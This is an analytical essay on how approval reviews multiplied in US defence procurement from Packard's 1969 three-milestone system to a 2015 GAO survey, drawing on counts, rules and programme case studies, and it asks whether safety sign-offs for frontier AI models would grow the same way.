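# How approval reviews multiply in defence procurement, and whether frontier AI releases would follow

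## Approval gates and the three set up for US weapons in 1969

Organisations that build large, costly or dangerous things usually approve them in stages. A fighter aircraft or a submarine, for example, begins as a proposal and goes through design and testing before production. A gate is a point where a named authority must approve a project before it can enter its next stage. US defence procurement officials call a gate between two phases of a weapons programme a milestone.

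In May 1969, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard set up three reviews for major weapons and a small council to hold them, giving the American milestones their lasting form. By 1979 many programmes went through more than three reviews, and preparing for one could take months. Accretion means this kind of growth over time, in the number of gates or in the scope, reviewers, documents or preparation of each.

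Approval gates are now forming in artificial intelligence too, as safety sign-offs for frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A sign-off is a decision by a developer, an evaluator or a government that a model may go on to further training, internal use or release. It may rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If reviews multiply around approval gates in general, and not only at the Pentagon, they should multiply around safety sign-offs too.

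### Why approval comes in stages

Spending on a weapon rises at each stage, and the programme becomes harder to cancel. *The Defense Systems Acquisition and Review Council* (Sidney, 1976) lists what the Secretary of Defense commits at each gate: funds for advanced development at the first, resources for full-scale engineering at the second, and much larger sums for production and deployment at the third. It says the first decision should come before any substantial spending on development and before anyone has ruled out a workable alternative. A Secretary who stops a programme at the first gate writes off some studies and test hardware. After the third gate, contractors have hired staff and bought tooling, and the armed service has planned around the weapon.

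Early estimates are also poor. In *Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009*, a history published by the US Army, Fox (2011) reckoned that major programmes still took over fifteen years, produced weapons that fell short of what planners had promised, and often cost two or three times the first estimate. An official who waits for test results therefore has much better information than one who decides from the proposal.

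A made-up example shows what a gate is worth. Suppose that production of a missile will cost $2 billion and that one design in five has a fault serious enough to make the missile not worth buying. Suppose too that a review after testing catches four such faults in five, and that the Secretary then stops the programme. On average the review saves 0.2 × 0.8 × $2 billion, or $320 million per programme. (This leaves aside good designs that reviewers reject by mistake.) The gate pays for itself as long as preparation and delay cost less than that. In general a gate is worth holding when

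p × d × L > C + D

where p is the chance that the project ought to stop, d the chance that the review finds this out and the authority acts on it, L the spending that stopping would still avoid, C the cost of preparing and holding the review, and D the cost of the delay.

If a second review followed a month later with no new tests in between, even a perfect one could save only about $95 million per programme, because fewer than one in twenty of the designs that passed the first review would still be faulty. It would probably save far less, because the reviewers would have the same evidence on which they passed the faulty designs the first time. Approval gates save the most when new evidence has arrived and a large commitment comes next. Packard's three decision points fit that description fairly well, but an extra review between them might not.

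Packard complained that the Pentagon committed to weapons too early. In *The Laird-Packard Way*, Fredrickson (2020) identifies three problems Packard kept raising: overly complex designs, poor management, and concurrency, the deliberate overlap of development and production. Under concurrency, a contractor starts building a weapon in quantity while engineers are still finding out whether it works. Fredrickson counts the F-111, C-5 and F-14 aircraft programmes among concurrency's disasters. Packard's answer was "fly before you buy", which meant delaying the production decision until the test results were in.

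In July 1969, a few weeks after Packard's memo, a panel of industry executives, government officials and outside experts discussed the drawbacks of waiting. Its conclusions appear in the Defense Science Board's *Report of the Panel on R&D Management* (1969). The panel agreed that the government should limit its production commitment until development and testing were far enough along. But it warned that an office which waited for complete prototype tests before even thinking about production could open a costly gap and end up buying obsolete weapons. It also disliked a newer idea, writing technical milestones into contracts so that one missed test would hold up everything after it. The panel thought the number of these "essential critical milestones" would probably grow, causing programmes to stop and start. That forecast concerned contract terms, not Packard's reviews, but it is an early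 sign that people in the field expected checkpoints to multiply.

### The memo of 30 May 1969

In his six-page memo, Packard created the Defense Systems Acquisition Review Council, or DSARC, to advise on whether a major programme was ready for its next phase. The fullest account of the arrangement is the Defense Systems Management College's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Defense Systems Acquisition Review Council* (1983), which a contractor prepared from the directives, interviews and the histories of sixteen programmes.

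The council was to meet at three points. The first was contract definition, when the government and its contractors work out what they will build and on what terms. The members considered whether the military needed the weapon and whether the plan would meet that need. At the second point, the start of full-scale development, they reviewed progress, confirmed the need again, and weighed the plans and the development risks. At the third, the start of production, they reviewed progress and need again, and asked whether engineers had resolved the technical problems and whether the design was practical to manufacture and support in the field.

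The council had four members: the Director of Defense Research and Engineering and the Assistant Secretaries of Defense for installations and logistics, for the budget (the Comptroller), and for systems analysis. The research director chaired the first two reviews, and the assistant secretary for logistics chaired the third. The chairman could invite others, such as the assistant secretary for manpower, when a review closely concerned their work. Packard wanted "coordinated evaluation and deliberation among senior managers", so the members were to attend themselves rather than send their staffs.

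The council advised the Secretary of Defense, who made the decision by signing a paper called the DCP (first Development Concept Paper, later Decision Coordinating Paper). The DCP could run to at most 20 pages. It recorded the case for the programme and the Secretary's decision, and served as a kind of contract between the Secretary and the armed service that ran the programme. According to the Defense Systems Management College's description of the early procedure, the service wrote a first draft from an outline that the Secretary's office had approved. The chairman's staff then reviewed and coordinated the draft, and sent it to the council members at least ten working days before they met.

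Packard also gave the council no say in day-to-day management, which he left to the service and its programme manager. The manager leads the programme office, the team that runs one weapons programme and prepares it for review. The council reviewed only programmes that already needed a decision paper and any others that Packard chose.

The charter also let the Secretary or Deputy Secretary order a review at other points in a programme's life, and any council member could request one by sending the chairman a memorandum. Three reviews were therefore normal, but there could be more. A member worried about cost or testing could easily ask for another, and the programme office would do most of the preparation. The clause was sensible, since programmes do run into trouble between milestones. But Packard included no procedure for removing a review that had stopped being useful, at least in the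 charter as the Defense Systems Management College summarises it.

The memo was short partly because it left out the procedures, which Packard told the research director and the logistics secretary to write together. The written rules were therefore bound to grow somewhat, and comparing the six pages of 1969 with a thick directive from years later is partly comparing a policy statement with detailed procedures.

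### What Packard inherited

Neither the three points nor the decision paper was new. According to *Origins of the Milestone acquisition process*, a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, a Pentagon instruction of 7 June 1962 already divided research and development by three "key decision points". The post reproduces a diagram of the instruction from a 1967 article. This is thin evidence of precedence, but it fits the Defense Science Board panel's 1969 report that existing policy required a programme to finish its concept studies before it could win approval for contract definition. The panel called that approval "the most important gate to pass" in starting a new weapon.

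The panel complained that the gate had often turned concept studies into a race for approval. Teams wrote papers to answer the objections they expected from approving officials, and left technical problems for engineers to discover later, when they were harder to solve. Staged approval assumes that a project gathers evidence and officials then test it at the gate. If the project gathers only the evidence that will get it through, p × d × L shrinks while the cost of preparation stays the same.

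The decision paper had been in use since late 1967 and was already slow. By July 1969 the Pentagon had selected about 75 programmes for the procedure, and the Secretary had approved some 25 papers, five of them that year. The Defense Science Board panel believed that very few of the approved papers still matched the state of their programmes. It blamed the need for signatures from offices that each wanted something different. Views inside an office could also shift between the junior official who first read a draft and the senior one who signed it. Budget decisions were made faster and left the papers out of date.

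Packard mainly added the council, a fixed set of senior people who would meet over each major programme at each of the three points, and an insistence on hardware tests before production. Acquisition Talk similarly credits him and the Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, with the new emphasis on prototypes and the organisation around the milestones. 1969 is therefore a good year from which to count formal reviews, although programmes already involved paperwork by then.

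### Five ways to count growth

People who complain that reviews have multiplied may mean several different things. Five of them lend themselves to counting.

| Measure | What to count | Starting point in 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | Points at which a programme must stop for approval | Three, with extra reviews possible |
| Questions per gate | Subjects on which reviewers expect an answer | About two to five, going by the 1983 evaluation's summary |
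| Reviewers | Council members, and the staff whom a programme must satisfy first | Four members; staff numbers unknown |
| Documents | Papers that a programme must write for the review, and their length | One decision paper of up to 20 pages |
| Preparation time | Time from the first work on a review to the decision | No overall figure |

The third row involves two groups of people. The first is functional staff, headquarters officials who each handle one subject, such as cost, testing or logistics, across all programmes. They advise the council's members but do not sit on the council. The second is intermediate staff, whom a project must brief before the formal review can take place. These briefings are called pre-briefs. Their number can double while the council stays at four members for years, so counting only the members would miss the increase.

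The measures can move in opposite directions. The decision paper of 1967 to 1969 was meant to be short, yet most of the selected programmes had no approved paper after more than a year and a half. A page limit keeps a document short but does not reduce the number of people who must agree on its wording. It may not even reduce the total paperwork. In 1980 the Pentagon halved the decision paper's limit to ten pages but introduced a companion paper of up to 60. Merging two gates into one lowers the number of gates, but preparing for the remaining review may well take longer if it covers the questions of both. Anyone who claims that a review system has grown, or that a reform has shrunk it, therefore needs to specify which measure they are using.

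The number of gates in the rules may differ from the number a programme actually meets, because there can be extra reviews and officials sometimes split one milestone into several meetings. The total number of reviews a department holds in a year also depends on how many programmes are under way, so it can rise or fall even if each programme faces the same reviews as before.

Preparation time is the hardest of the five to measure, and some of it predates the council. The Defense Science Board panel wrote that programme managers often spent more time briefing staff than running their programmes, but the council was only a few weeks old by then and can hardly have been the cause. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, claimed in testimony for Senate hearings in December 1971 that programmes used virtually all of their approval documents to gain approval,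 then filed them away once the money came through. Acquisition Talk's *Rickover slams the Laird/Packard Reforms* (2018) reprints the testimony. This was his own judgement, and he gave no count. He also predicted that the bureaucracy would carry out Packard's directive in a way that made matters worse.

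## How the written rules and the number of reviews changed, 1969 to 1983

The Pentagon took two years to turn Packard's memo into a formal directive, number 5000.1, issued in July 1971. Officials rewrote the rules in January 1975, December 1975, January 1977 and March 1980. In 1981 a new administration began cutting them back. The Defense Systems Management College compared these versions in its 1983 evaluation and counted the reviews the council held through 1982. The rules grew longer through the 1970s, but the council held fewer and fewer reviews after 1974.

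### Extra decision points and a fourth milestone

The 1971 directive changed little. It kept the three milestones and set the threshold for a major programme at $50 million in development costs or $200 million in production costs. Urgent programmes could qualify below those amounts.

The first real change came in January 1975, when a new charter for the council replaced Packard's memo. Besides the three milestones, the charter allowed unspecified "additional decision points" where a programme's structure called for them. The council had already been holding extra reviews for some years, even of programmes that were keeping to their agreed limits, usually to look at the choice of a contractor, a phase of testing or the preparations for production.

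Officials had also begun to split the milestones. The Navy's LAMPS Mk III, an anti-submarine helicopter system, passed milestones I and II at a single meeting in June 1972. It then went through milestones IIA in July 1973, IIB in 1976, IIC in 1978, IIIA in 1981 and IIIB in 1982.

Some split milestones made sense, because two production reviews let the Secretary of Defense release money early for parts that take a long time to make and hold back the rest until engineers have finished more tests. The F-16 fighter had a IIIA review in January 1977, when the Air Force wanted $175 million for such parts, and a IIIB review that October. But the European countries buying the aircraft had already released $166 million of their own, and according to the American decision paper, their commitment overshadowed the decision. The Air Force still went through the whole procedure, though a review so unlikely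 to stop the programme was probably worth very little.

The fourth milestone originated outside the Pentagon. In April 1976 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies in Circular A-109 to establish their mission needs before choosing a system. The Pentagon responded in January 1977 by adding milestone 0, at which the Secretary approved a "mission element need statement". The Acquisition Advisory Group, a panel reporting to the Deputy Secretary, had warned in September 1975 against making this early work an extension of the council's procedure. It had also asked the Pentagon to limit the council to milestones I, II and III and to about 40 programmes. The College's evaluators thought the 1977 directives often did the opposite of what the panel had recommended.

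Milestone 0 added a decision and a document but apparently not a council meeting, because the council normally met only at the three later milestones. The 1977 drafters also dropped the phrase "additional decision points", although split milestones such as IIIA and IIIB were common by then. Anyone who counted gates from the directives alone would therefore find an increase from three to four and miss the split milestones.

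### Members, papers and lead times

The other parts of the rules grew much more than the number of milestones did.

| | 1969 | 1975 | 1977 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones | 3 | 3, plus "additional decision points" | 4 | 4 |
| Permanent council members | 4 | 4, plus 2 for programmes in their fields | 6 | 6 |
| Other named participants and advisers | None | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Limit on the decision paper | 20 pages | 20 pages | 20 pages | 10 pages, plus a 60-page summary |
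| Planning meeting before the review | None in the memo | Optional, about 60 days ahead | Compulsory, 4 to 6 months ahead | Compulsory, 6 months ahead |
| Size of a major programme (development / production) | No figure | $50m / $200m | $75m / $300m | $100m / $500m |

The council grew by only two members. The list of advisers was longer, and most of them covered a single subject, such as cost, testing, logistics, intelligence or NATO affairs. This gave functional staff a recognised place at the review. In 1980 the drafters excluded the head of the armed service that ran the programme from the meeting and limited him to the work before and after it.

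Each service also set up a council, which reviewed a programme before the Pentagon's council did. The Army's had eight principal members in 1972 and nineteen by 1981, including the chairman. In October 1979 the Army set limits on attendance, which still allowed 41 people in the conference room and four or five more in the projection room. The Army's 1975 regulation contained fourteen pages of checklists. The Air Force's regulation was still only three pages long in 1977, with the Pentagon directives attached.

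The combined limit for the documents in 1980 was 70 pages, three and a half times Packard's original 20. The papers themselves probably grew by less than that in 1980, because the 1975 charter had already added so many topics that programme offices struggled to fit them into 20 pages, and the evaluators concluded that the offices had exceeded the limit. However, the 70 pages excluded the summary's funding annex and a new "milestone reference file" of existing programme documents, which the programme had to supply to the Pentagon's staff.

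The decision paper lost much of its authority when it was shortened. Under the 1980 rules the Secretary no longer signed it and instead recorded his decision in a separate memorandum. In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had criticised how long the Pentagon took to approve these papers, and the drafters effectively dealt with the complaint by abolishing the approval. The evaluators regretted losing the signed paper, which had served as a contract between the Secretary and the service. In the programmes they studied, people did not know which version of the paper had supported the decision.

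The number of questions grew too. Packard's memo listed ten items or fewer for each review, which amounted to a handful of broad questions. By 1980 the instruction had ten or twelve pages of subjects for reviewers to consider (the evaluators give both figures), plus another 25 pages on procedure, according to Appendix A of their evaluation. The evaluators suspected that this much detail at every milestone would cause successive reviews to cover the same subjects again.

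The lead times lengthened along with the documents. Under the 1980 instruction, preparation ran roughly as follows:

- Six months before the review, a planning meeting chose the issues that the papers should emphasise.
- At three months, the members received drafts of the decision paper and the summary, and they had a month to comment.
- At fifteen days, the final papers were due, with preliminary staff reports on cost, testing and manpower.
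- At five days, there was a pre-brief, by which each member had to have a final position on every issue.
- At three days, the final staff reports were due.

Packard had wanted the senior managers to deliberate together, but under this timetable they would fix their positions before they met, and two days before some of the evidence was final. In 1978 the Army added an earlier step, a planning meeting about eleven months before its own council met.

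### The yearly counts

The council held 319 reviews of about 160 programmes between 1969 and 1982. The evaluators separated the milestone reviews from "programme reviews", which took place outside the milestones.

| Year | Milestone I | Milestone II | Milestone III | Programme reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1970 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| 1971 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 24 |
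| 1972 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 32 |
| 1973 | 4 | 17 | 8 | 10 | 39 |
| 1974 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 17 | 41 |
| 1975 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 37 |
| 1976 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 31 |
| 1977 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 20 |
| 1978 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| 1979 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 1980 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 1982 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| All years | 45 | 92 | 85 | 97 | 319 |

Extra reviews were common from early on. Programme reviews made up 61 of the 173 reviews from 1971 to 1975, or 35 per cent, and most of these took place before the 1975 charter mentioned additional decision points. Officials evidently used the clause in Packard's memo that allowed extra reviews.

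The total then fell by about 70 per cent between 1974 and 1979, before the cuts of 1981 began. Part of the fall came after a large group of programmes had moved through the milestones. Milestone I reviews peaked in 1971 and 1972, milestone II reviews in 1973, and milestone III (production) reviews reached eleven in 1975. There were also eleven production reviews in 1970, but these almost certainly concerned weapons that were in development before the council existed. Fewer new programmes followed. The council held 27 milestone I reviews up to the end of 1974 and only 18 in the next eight years.

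Programme reviews fell from eight in 1976 to one in 1977. Relabelling them as milestone reviews, such as IIAs and IIIBs, cannot explain much of the fall, because milestone reviews also fell, from 23 to 19.

### Five or six reviews, or two?

The best-known complaint that reviews had multiplied came in the middle of this decline. In *Defense Resource Management Study*, a report requested by the President, Rice (1979) called the council an excellent concept but thought its reviews too frequent and too far-reaching. He wrote that a programme faced three major reviews in theory, but "three soon became many". A typical programme would now have at least five or six, and some had been through a dozen.

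Rice was just as concerned about what happened before each review. As many as ten offices in the service examined a programme first, as did the deputies of the council's members. Each could raise any number of issues and had to be satisfied. Preparation could occupy much of the programme office for six months. Yet the reviewers often neglected the essential question of whether there would be enough money for the programme. Rice blamed this for later delays and higher costs.

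If the College's totals are right, the council held 319 reviews of about 160 programmes, an average of 2.0 per programme, which is fewer than the three Packard intended. Rice called five or six typical, so this average is very unlikely to be a complete account of the reviews.

One reason for the gap is that the count covers only part of many programmes' lives. A weapon that was close to production in 1969 had only milestone III left, and one that passed milestone I in 1982 had most of its reviews still to come. Both lower the average. A rough model shows by how much. Suppose that programmes begin at a steady rate and that each has R reviews spread evenly over T years. If someone counts reviews over a window of W years, and includes every programme that was under way at some point in the window, then

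average count = R × W / (W + T)

In interviews, the evaluators recorded a complaint that the rules changed every two or three years, while a programme could last seven to ten. By the end of 1982 the council had existed for only about 13.6 years, so some programmes had not finished when their reviews were counted. If a complete programme lasts ten years, the observed average of 2.0 reviews implies about 3.5 over its full life. If it lasts fifteen, the figure is 4.2, and an average of five would require about twenty years. More programmes started early in the period than late, so the estimates of 3.5 and 4.2 are probably too high. Counting unfinished programmes therefore explains a good part of the gap between two reviews and five, but not all of it.

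The list of 160 also included programmes that the council reviewed only once, because the Secretary took a special interest in them. These are poor evidence of how ordinary weapons were reviewed. The evaluators excluded them, along with other programmes that had too little history to study, and kept 56 that had two or more reviews. Those 56 had about 200 reviews between them, 62.7 per cent of the total, or an average of 3.6 per programme.

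Some of the 56 programmes were unfinished in 1982, which lowers that figure, but the evaluators chose only programmes with at least two reviews, which raises it. The group also omits some programmes with repeated reviews, since the other 104 or so had about 119 reviews between them. The evaluators left out some older programmes that kept returning for production decisions after milestone III, because those decisions were mainly about allocating money.

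The sixteen programmes that the College studied in detail allow a more direct check. Its tables list six dated reviews each for LAMPS and the Roland air-defence missile, and five each for the A-10 attack aircraft, the Harpoon anti-ship missile, the air-launched cruise missile and the Army's fighting vehicle. The other ten had four or fewer. When Rice reported in February 1979, only the A-10, Harpoon and Roland had reached five. None of the sixteen came near a dozen, although Rice may have known of other programmes that did, or may have counted meetings that the College did not.

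The fall in the yearly totals may also help to explain Rice's figure. According to the evaluators, the number of programmes with an estimated cost above $1 billion barely changed, from 54 in December 1976 to 56 in December 1979. The council held 31 reviews in 1976 and 12 in 1979, or 0.57 and 0.21 reviews per large programme. A ten-year programme would have had nearly six reviews at the 1976 rate but only about two at the 1979 rate. These rates are too high, because the council also reviewed smaller programmes, but the drop is large. The government commissioned Rice's study in November 1977, and the people his staff consulted probably had the mid-1970s in mind.

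Five or six reviews was therefore a fair estimate for a large, troubled or complicated programme of that period, but too high for major programmes in general. Three or four is a better estimate for a major programme that the council followed from start to finish. "Three soon became many" was true of some programmes in the first half of the decade, but by the time Rice wrote it, the council was holding fewer reviews each year.

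### Which of the five measures grew

The numbers of questions, reviewers and documents all grew between 1969 and 1980. The written rules are good evidence of this growth but weaker evidence of its size, because staff could ask about matters that no directive mentioned and programme offices could exceed a page limit. It is also harder to establish how many people a programme actually had to satisfy than to count the names on a list, particularly once each service had its own council.

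The number of reviews grew much less than the paperwork. The rules gained one milestone, and some programmes went through two or three more reviews than Packard had planned, mostly because of split milestones and programme reviews. The number did not rise steadily over the decade, and the council met less often in 1979 than in 1970. The paperwork must therefore have grown between those years because each review required more of it.

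Preparation time probably grew as well, but the evidence is indirect. The compulsory planning meeting at six months matches Rice's estimate of how long preparation could take, and the evaluators linked the earlier date to the larger documents. Neither source measured the same kind of review in both 1970 and 1980.

The more dramatic figures from the period measure how long programmes took, not how many reviews they faced. In the Department of Defense's *Implementation of Recommendations of the Defense Science Board 1977 Summer Study* (1978), the Secretary of Defense passed on the board's conclusion that the time a programme took to reach milestone II had nearly tripled. In a comment in the Defense Systems Management College's *Defense Systems Management Review* (1980), John Richardson, the president of Hughes Aircraft, said that the time needed to field effective equipment had doubled or tripled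 as the bureaucracy grew. That time included designing, building prototypes and waiting for money. Packard had asked for more hardware testing before the large commitments, so some of the added time may have been what he wanted.

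## What it takes to pass one gate: programme files and a survey

Directives and yearly totals show little about how much work a programme office did for a single review. The best early evidence comes from the sixteen programmes that the Defense Systems Management College studied for its 1983 evaluation. A 2014 survey by congressional auditors gives figures for a later generation of weapons.

### Sixteen programmes and their incomplete files

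The evaluators wanted a representative sample of the programmes the council had reviewed. They began with the 56 that had two or more reviews and dropped 18 that did not appear in the Pentagon's regular cost reports to Congress. They then chose programmes from the remaining 38 whose costs had grown very little or a great deal. Growth from engineering changes and poor estimates had to be below 10 per cent or above 30 per cent, and growth from schedule changes had to be below 5 per cent or above 15 per cent.

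Thirteen programmes met both conditions, but they were not well balanced across services and types of weapon, so the evaluators made the final choice partly by judgement. They added the F-16 and the air-launched cruise missile, for example, and left out the M-1 tank because it was already the subject of a current or recent College study. They also wanted Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, but had trouble getting data on it and took a towed sonar called TACTAS instead. The final sample has a reasonable spread of large, prominent programmes, but it is not random, so its averages may not hold for all 160.

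For each programme, the evaluators looked for papers at four levels: the Secretary of Defense's staff, the service's headquarters, the command that bought its equipment, and the programme office. Many files were missing. Some offices had moved or reorganised and thrown out their older papers, and most of the people who had prepared the reviews had changed jobs. Nobody in the Pentagon kept a full set of decision papers, or even a list of the latest versions.

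This matters most for the figures on preparation. The ones quoted below are mostly the programme offices' own estimates, and all concern reviews held between 1979 and 1982. They show what a gate required in those years but not how much the work had grown since 1970.

### NAVSTAR's 70 meetings

In January 1979 the programme office for NAVSTAR, the satellite navigation system now better known as GPS, began to prepare for its milestone II review, which covered full-scale development. The office assigned three captains to coordinate the work. It also lent an officer to the Air Force's headquarters staff for nearly six months, because several services had a stake in the system.

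The office estimated that it took part in about 70 meetings and briefings before the review. The Defense Systems Management College names 18 of the main ones, all from April and May. Eleven covered the programme as a whole, four dealt with its cost and three with its testing. The general briefing went to six bodies in the Air Force, from the organisation that managed its space programmes up to its acquisition council. The office also briefed two bodies in the Army and three in the Navy.

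Meanwhile the list of issues kept growing. Officials had met on 4 January to choose the issues and outline the decision paper. In April the Secretary's staff raised more, including the system's tactical uses, its production and a lack of detail on logistics. By 24 May, less than two weeks before the review, they had added the location of a control station, the system's usefulness and the alternatives to it. The last two were basic questions, and someone should have raised them in January if they were still open.

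The text of the decision paper hardly changed during this time. The programme office called the procedure a "squeaking wheel" process because each functional area that wanted more attention got its own annex.

The council met on 5 June, a week later than planned. Three of the four offices that Packard had originally put on the council sent substitutes, and only the head of programme analysis came in person. The Secretary's decision took another 80 days because officials were still arguing over the programme's funding. By mid-July the contractors' proposals were close to expiring, and the Air Force had to ask for the money before anyone had signed the decision. It got the money, and the decision was signed on 24 August.

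NAVSTAR's preparation may have been unusually heavy because the programme involved more than one military service. Other offices reported lower numbers or measured the work differently.

| Programme | Review | Preparation reported |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSTAR, satellite navigation | Full-scale development, June 1979 | About 70 meetings and briefings |
| Copperhead, laser-guided artillery shell | Production, November 1979 | Six people full time for about five months, and 25 others as needed |
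| Army fighting vehicle | Special review, October 1980 | 22 briefings |
| GLCM, ground-launched cruise missile | Programme review, November 1981 | About 21 person-months in three months |
| LAMPS Mk III, anti-submarine helicopter | Production, June 1982 | About 46 briefings and meetings |

The GLCM figure amounts to seven people working full time for three months. Copperhead's six full-time staff come to 30 person-months, not counting the other 25. Its programme manager also spent much of his time "walking the halls of the Pentagon to get everyone on board". Meanwhile, his office was running tests and negotiating contracts, because a production review comes when a programme is busiest.

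Programme offices staffed the reviews in different ways. The director of the air-launched cruise missile programme worked on the review and left daily management to his deputy. The office for the Navy's FFG frigate assigned the review to its deputy, with a special task force, and put staff on a six-day week with paid overtime.

### How one review becomes dozens

It was not unusual for a programme office to report 30, 40, 50 or more briefings for one council meeting. A senior officer would not hear a briefing until his staff had heard it and finished their own work on it, so each level of command needed two or three briefings before the programme could move up to the next. Specialists in subjects such as cost and testing needed separate briefings.

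A simple illustration gives numbers of about the right size. Suppose that there are five levels between the programme office and the council, with two or three staff briefings at each, and that the programme must present three subjects separately. Then

briefings = levels × briefings per level × subjects

which gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 at the low end and 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 at the high end.

Because the factors multiply, a small addition to the rules can create a lot of work. The evaluators' general description has four main subjects (the programme, cost, logistics, and testing), and a fourth subject would raise the total to between 40 and 60 briefings. One new specialist adviser to the council could therefore add ten or fifteen briefings, even without a new gate or council member. Removing one level of command would eliminate six to nine.

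The formula overstates the number of scheduled briefings for GLCM, because the specialist subjects skipped several levels. The GLCM office's calendar lists twelve main sessions in the ten weeks before the review: a planning meeting, three briefings on testing, two on manpower and logistics, and six on the programme as a whole. There were also many informal meetings, which the calendar omits. The office was near Washington, and officials often called on it at short notice to answer questions before they became issues. The formula shows how the total could reach several dozen, but it does not reconstruct any one programme's calendar.

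Most of this work took place inside the armed service. Only two of the twelve sessions on the GLCM calendar were with the Secretary's staff, and the other ten were internal to the Air Force. The general briefing went to six Air Force audiences in just over four weeks, with 22 to 30 people attending where the office recorded a number. Cancelling the council's meeting would have removed the internal sessions only if the Air Force had also decided it could do without them.

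The staff also asked for more than the senior officials wanted. In late 1977 the Army was preparing for a review of its Roland missile, where it would request $55 million for production facilities. The Secretary's staff gave the Army about a dozen topics to cover, from armour plating to the missile's place among its other air defences. Less than two months later, the research director wrote that his main concerns were recent tests, the schedule and the cost. The evaluators thought the staff either did not know what their superiors wanted or were using the review to catch up on the programme.

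### Slow decisions and absent members

Across the sixteen programmes, the Secretary's decision came an average of 45 days after the council met, with a median of 37 and a range of 3 to 162. In March 1980 the Pentagon set a goal of 15 working days. Five of the reviews for which the Defense Systems Management College gives dates came after that. Two of them met the goal, at 13 and 14 calendar days, and the other three took 61, 63 and 162.

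The 162-day wait followed the LAMPS production review of June 1982. The Secretary's programme analysts and the Navy could not agree on how many helicopters to buy, and the decision memorandum eventually left the number out. Meanwhile, the Navy had verbal permission to start buying. Such informal approvals were common enough that the evaluators found no direct sign of harm from late decisions in any of the programmes. The real delay was therefore shorter than the 45 days suggest, and the formal decision sometimes recorded what people were already doing.

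The council's senior members often stayed away from its meetings. The evaluators checked how often the holders of the four offices that made up Packard's original council attended 36 reviews of the sixteen programmes. The research director came to 26, the head of programme analysis to 23, the Comptroller to 20 and the assistant secretary for logistics to 16. On average, they attended 59 per cent of the reviews in person. Only 55 per cent of the reviews had three or more of the four present.

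Attendance got worse. In a wider group of programmes, fewer than a quarter of the reviews held from 1979 to 1982 had three of the four members present, and none had all four. Substitutes took all four seats in January 1980, when the council considered production of the Army's fighting vehicle. Nearly everyone in the vehicle's programme office had spent the previous three months working full time on the review.

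Sending deputies removed one of the main reasons for holding a council. If staff officers had examined the programme at every level and other staff officers then represented the members, the final meeting was in many cases one more staff review. The members' absences do not prove that the decisions were worse, because a well-briefed deputy might have asked better questions than his superior.

### Effective but inefficient

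The evaluators concluded that the process was effective but its procedures were inefficient. "Effective" meant that programmes moved to the next phase only after a review and the Secretary's authorisation, that managers got the decisions they needed, and that the process brought some discipline to the work. The inefficiencies they listed included poor early planning, the large number of pre-briefs, the use of substitutes, and programme plans too vague to judge progress against.

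This is a fairly weak sense of "effective", since a gate could do all of that without improving any weapon. Even by this standard, the programmes varied. SOTAS, an Army radar system, went before the council in May 1981 with rising costs and a failing schedule. The Pentagon gave the Army 60 days to propose something better, and the programme then slowly came to an end. TACTAS, by contrast, broke its cost and schedule limits in 1977. The Navy cancelled the development contracts and started again on a new plan, with a four-year delay, and the council did not review the programme again in that time.

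The preparation itself did some good. The Defense Systems Management College found that reviews affected programmes mainly while offices were preparing for them, and much less at the meeting. In August 1973, for instance, the basic need for NAVSTAR was challenged at the research director's pre-briefs for its first review. The Air Force spent about two more months making its case, and changed its technical approach to suit the Secretary's staff. In late 1975 the council cancelled its production meetings on the A-10 aircraft and the FFG frigate because the staffs had already settled their differences while agreeing the decision paper. The frigate office had worked its six-day weeks to prepare for the cancelled meeting, but the work still produced an approval. Some pre-briefs are therefore where the actual review happens, though it is hard to tell them from the repeats.

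The evaluators also said that nobody could show that the preparation raised costs or lengthened programmes, though they warned that a long period of uncertainty could leave a programme exposed to other pressures. Critics who blamed the reviews for late and expensive weapons therefore could not cite this study as proof. But the study is also weak evidence that reviews had no effect on cost or schedule. All sixteen programmes went through review, so the evaluators had no unreviewed programmes to compare them with, and many of the records were missing. They would probably have missed a moderate effect.

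### Two years and 5,600 staff days

Thirty years later Congress asked the General Accounting Office, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to look for steps in the Pentagon's procedure that added little or no value. For *Acquisition Reform* (2015), GAO surveyed 24 managers of major programmes that had passed a milestone since 2010. Milestones now had letters, and eleven of the programmes had passed milestone B, the entry to full development, while thirteen had passed milestone C, the entry to production.

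A programme had to meet up to 49 information requirements at milestone B, and 44 of those also applied at milestone C. They ranged from the overall plan for buying the weapon to a plan for controlling corrosion. Some documents covered several requirements, and some requirements applied only to certain programmes, such as those that launch satellites.

Completing the whole set of requirements took more than two years on average. A single requirement took about a year, half of it for writing and half for review and approval. The writing took an average of 5,600 staff days per programme. Two offices that kept a record had spent 3,800 and 9,867 staff days.

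Government Executive's *Pentagon Acquisition Bosses Ho-Hum on Multiple Reviews for Passing Milestones* mistakenly gave this figure as 5,600 hours, which would be only 700 eight-hour days. Andrew (2015) confirmed in *Opportunities to Streamline DOD's Milestone Review Process* that the correct unit is days. Andrew, an assistant director at GAO who worked on the survey, also noted that the figure leaves out the time reviewers spent, which nobody had tracked.

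At about 225 working days a year, 5,600 staff days come to 25 person-years, or a dozen people working full time for two years. At an assumed round figure of $200,000 per person-year, the writing cost about $5 million. A programme counted as major if its development would cost more than $480 million or its procurement more than $2.79 billion. The writing therefore cost roughly 1 per cent of the smallest development budget that qualified a programme as major, and a much smaller share of a large programme's budget.

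The salaries in C, the cost of preparation in the earlier discussion of a gate's value, look affordable. Programmes probably lose more through delay and through diverting managers from supervising contractors, but GAO's survey measures neither loss. The two years it reports are the time the paperwork took, and engineers were presumably working for much of that time, so the delay was probably shorter. Nobody knows how much sooner the programmes would have reached their milestones with half the documents.

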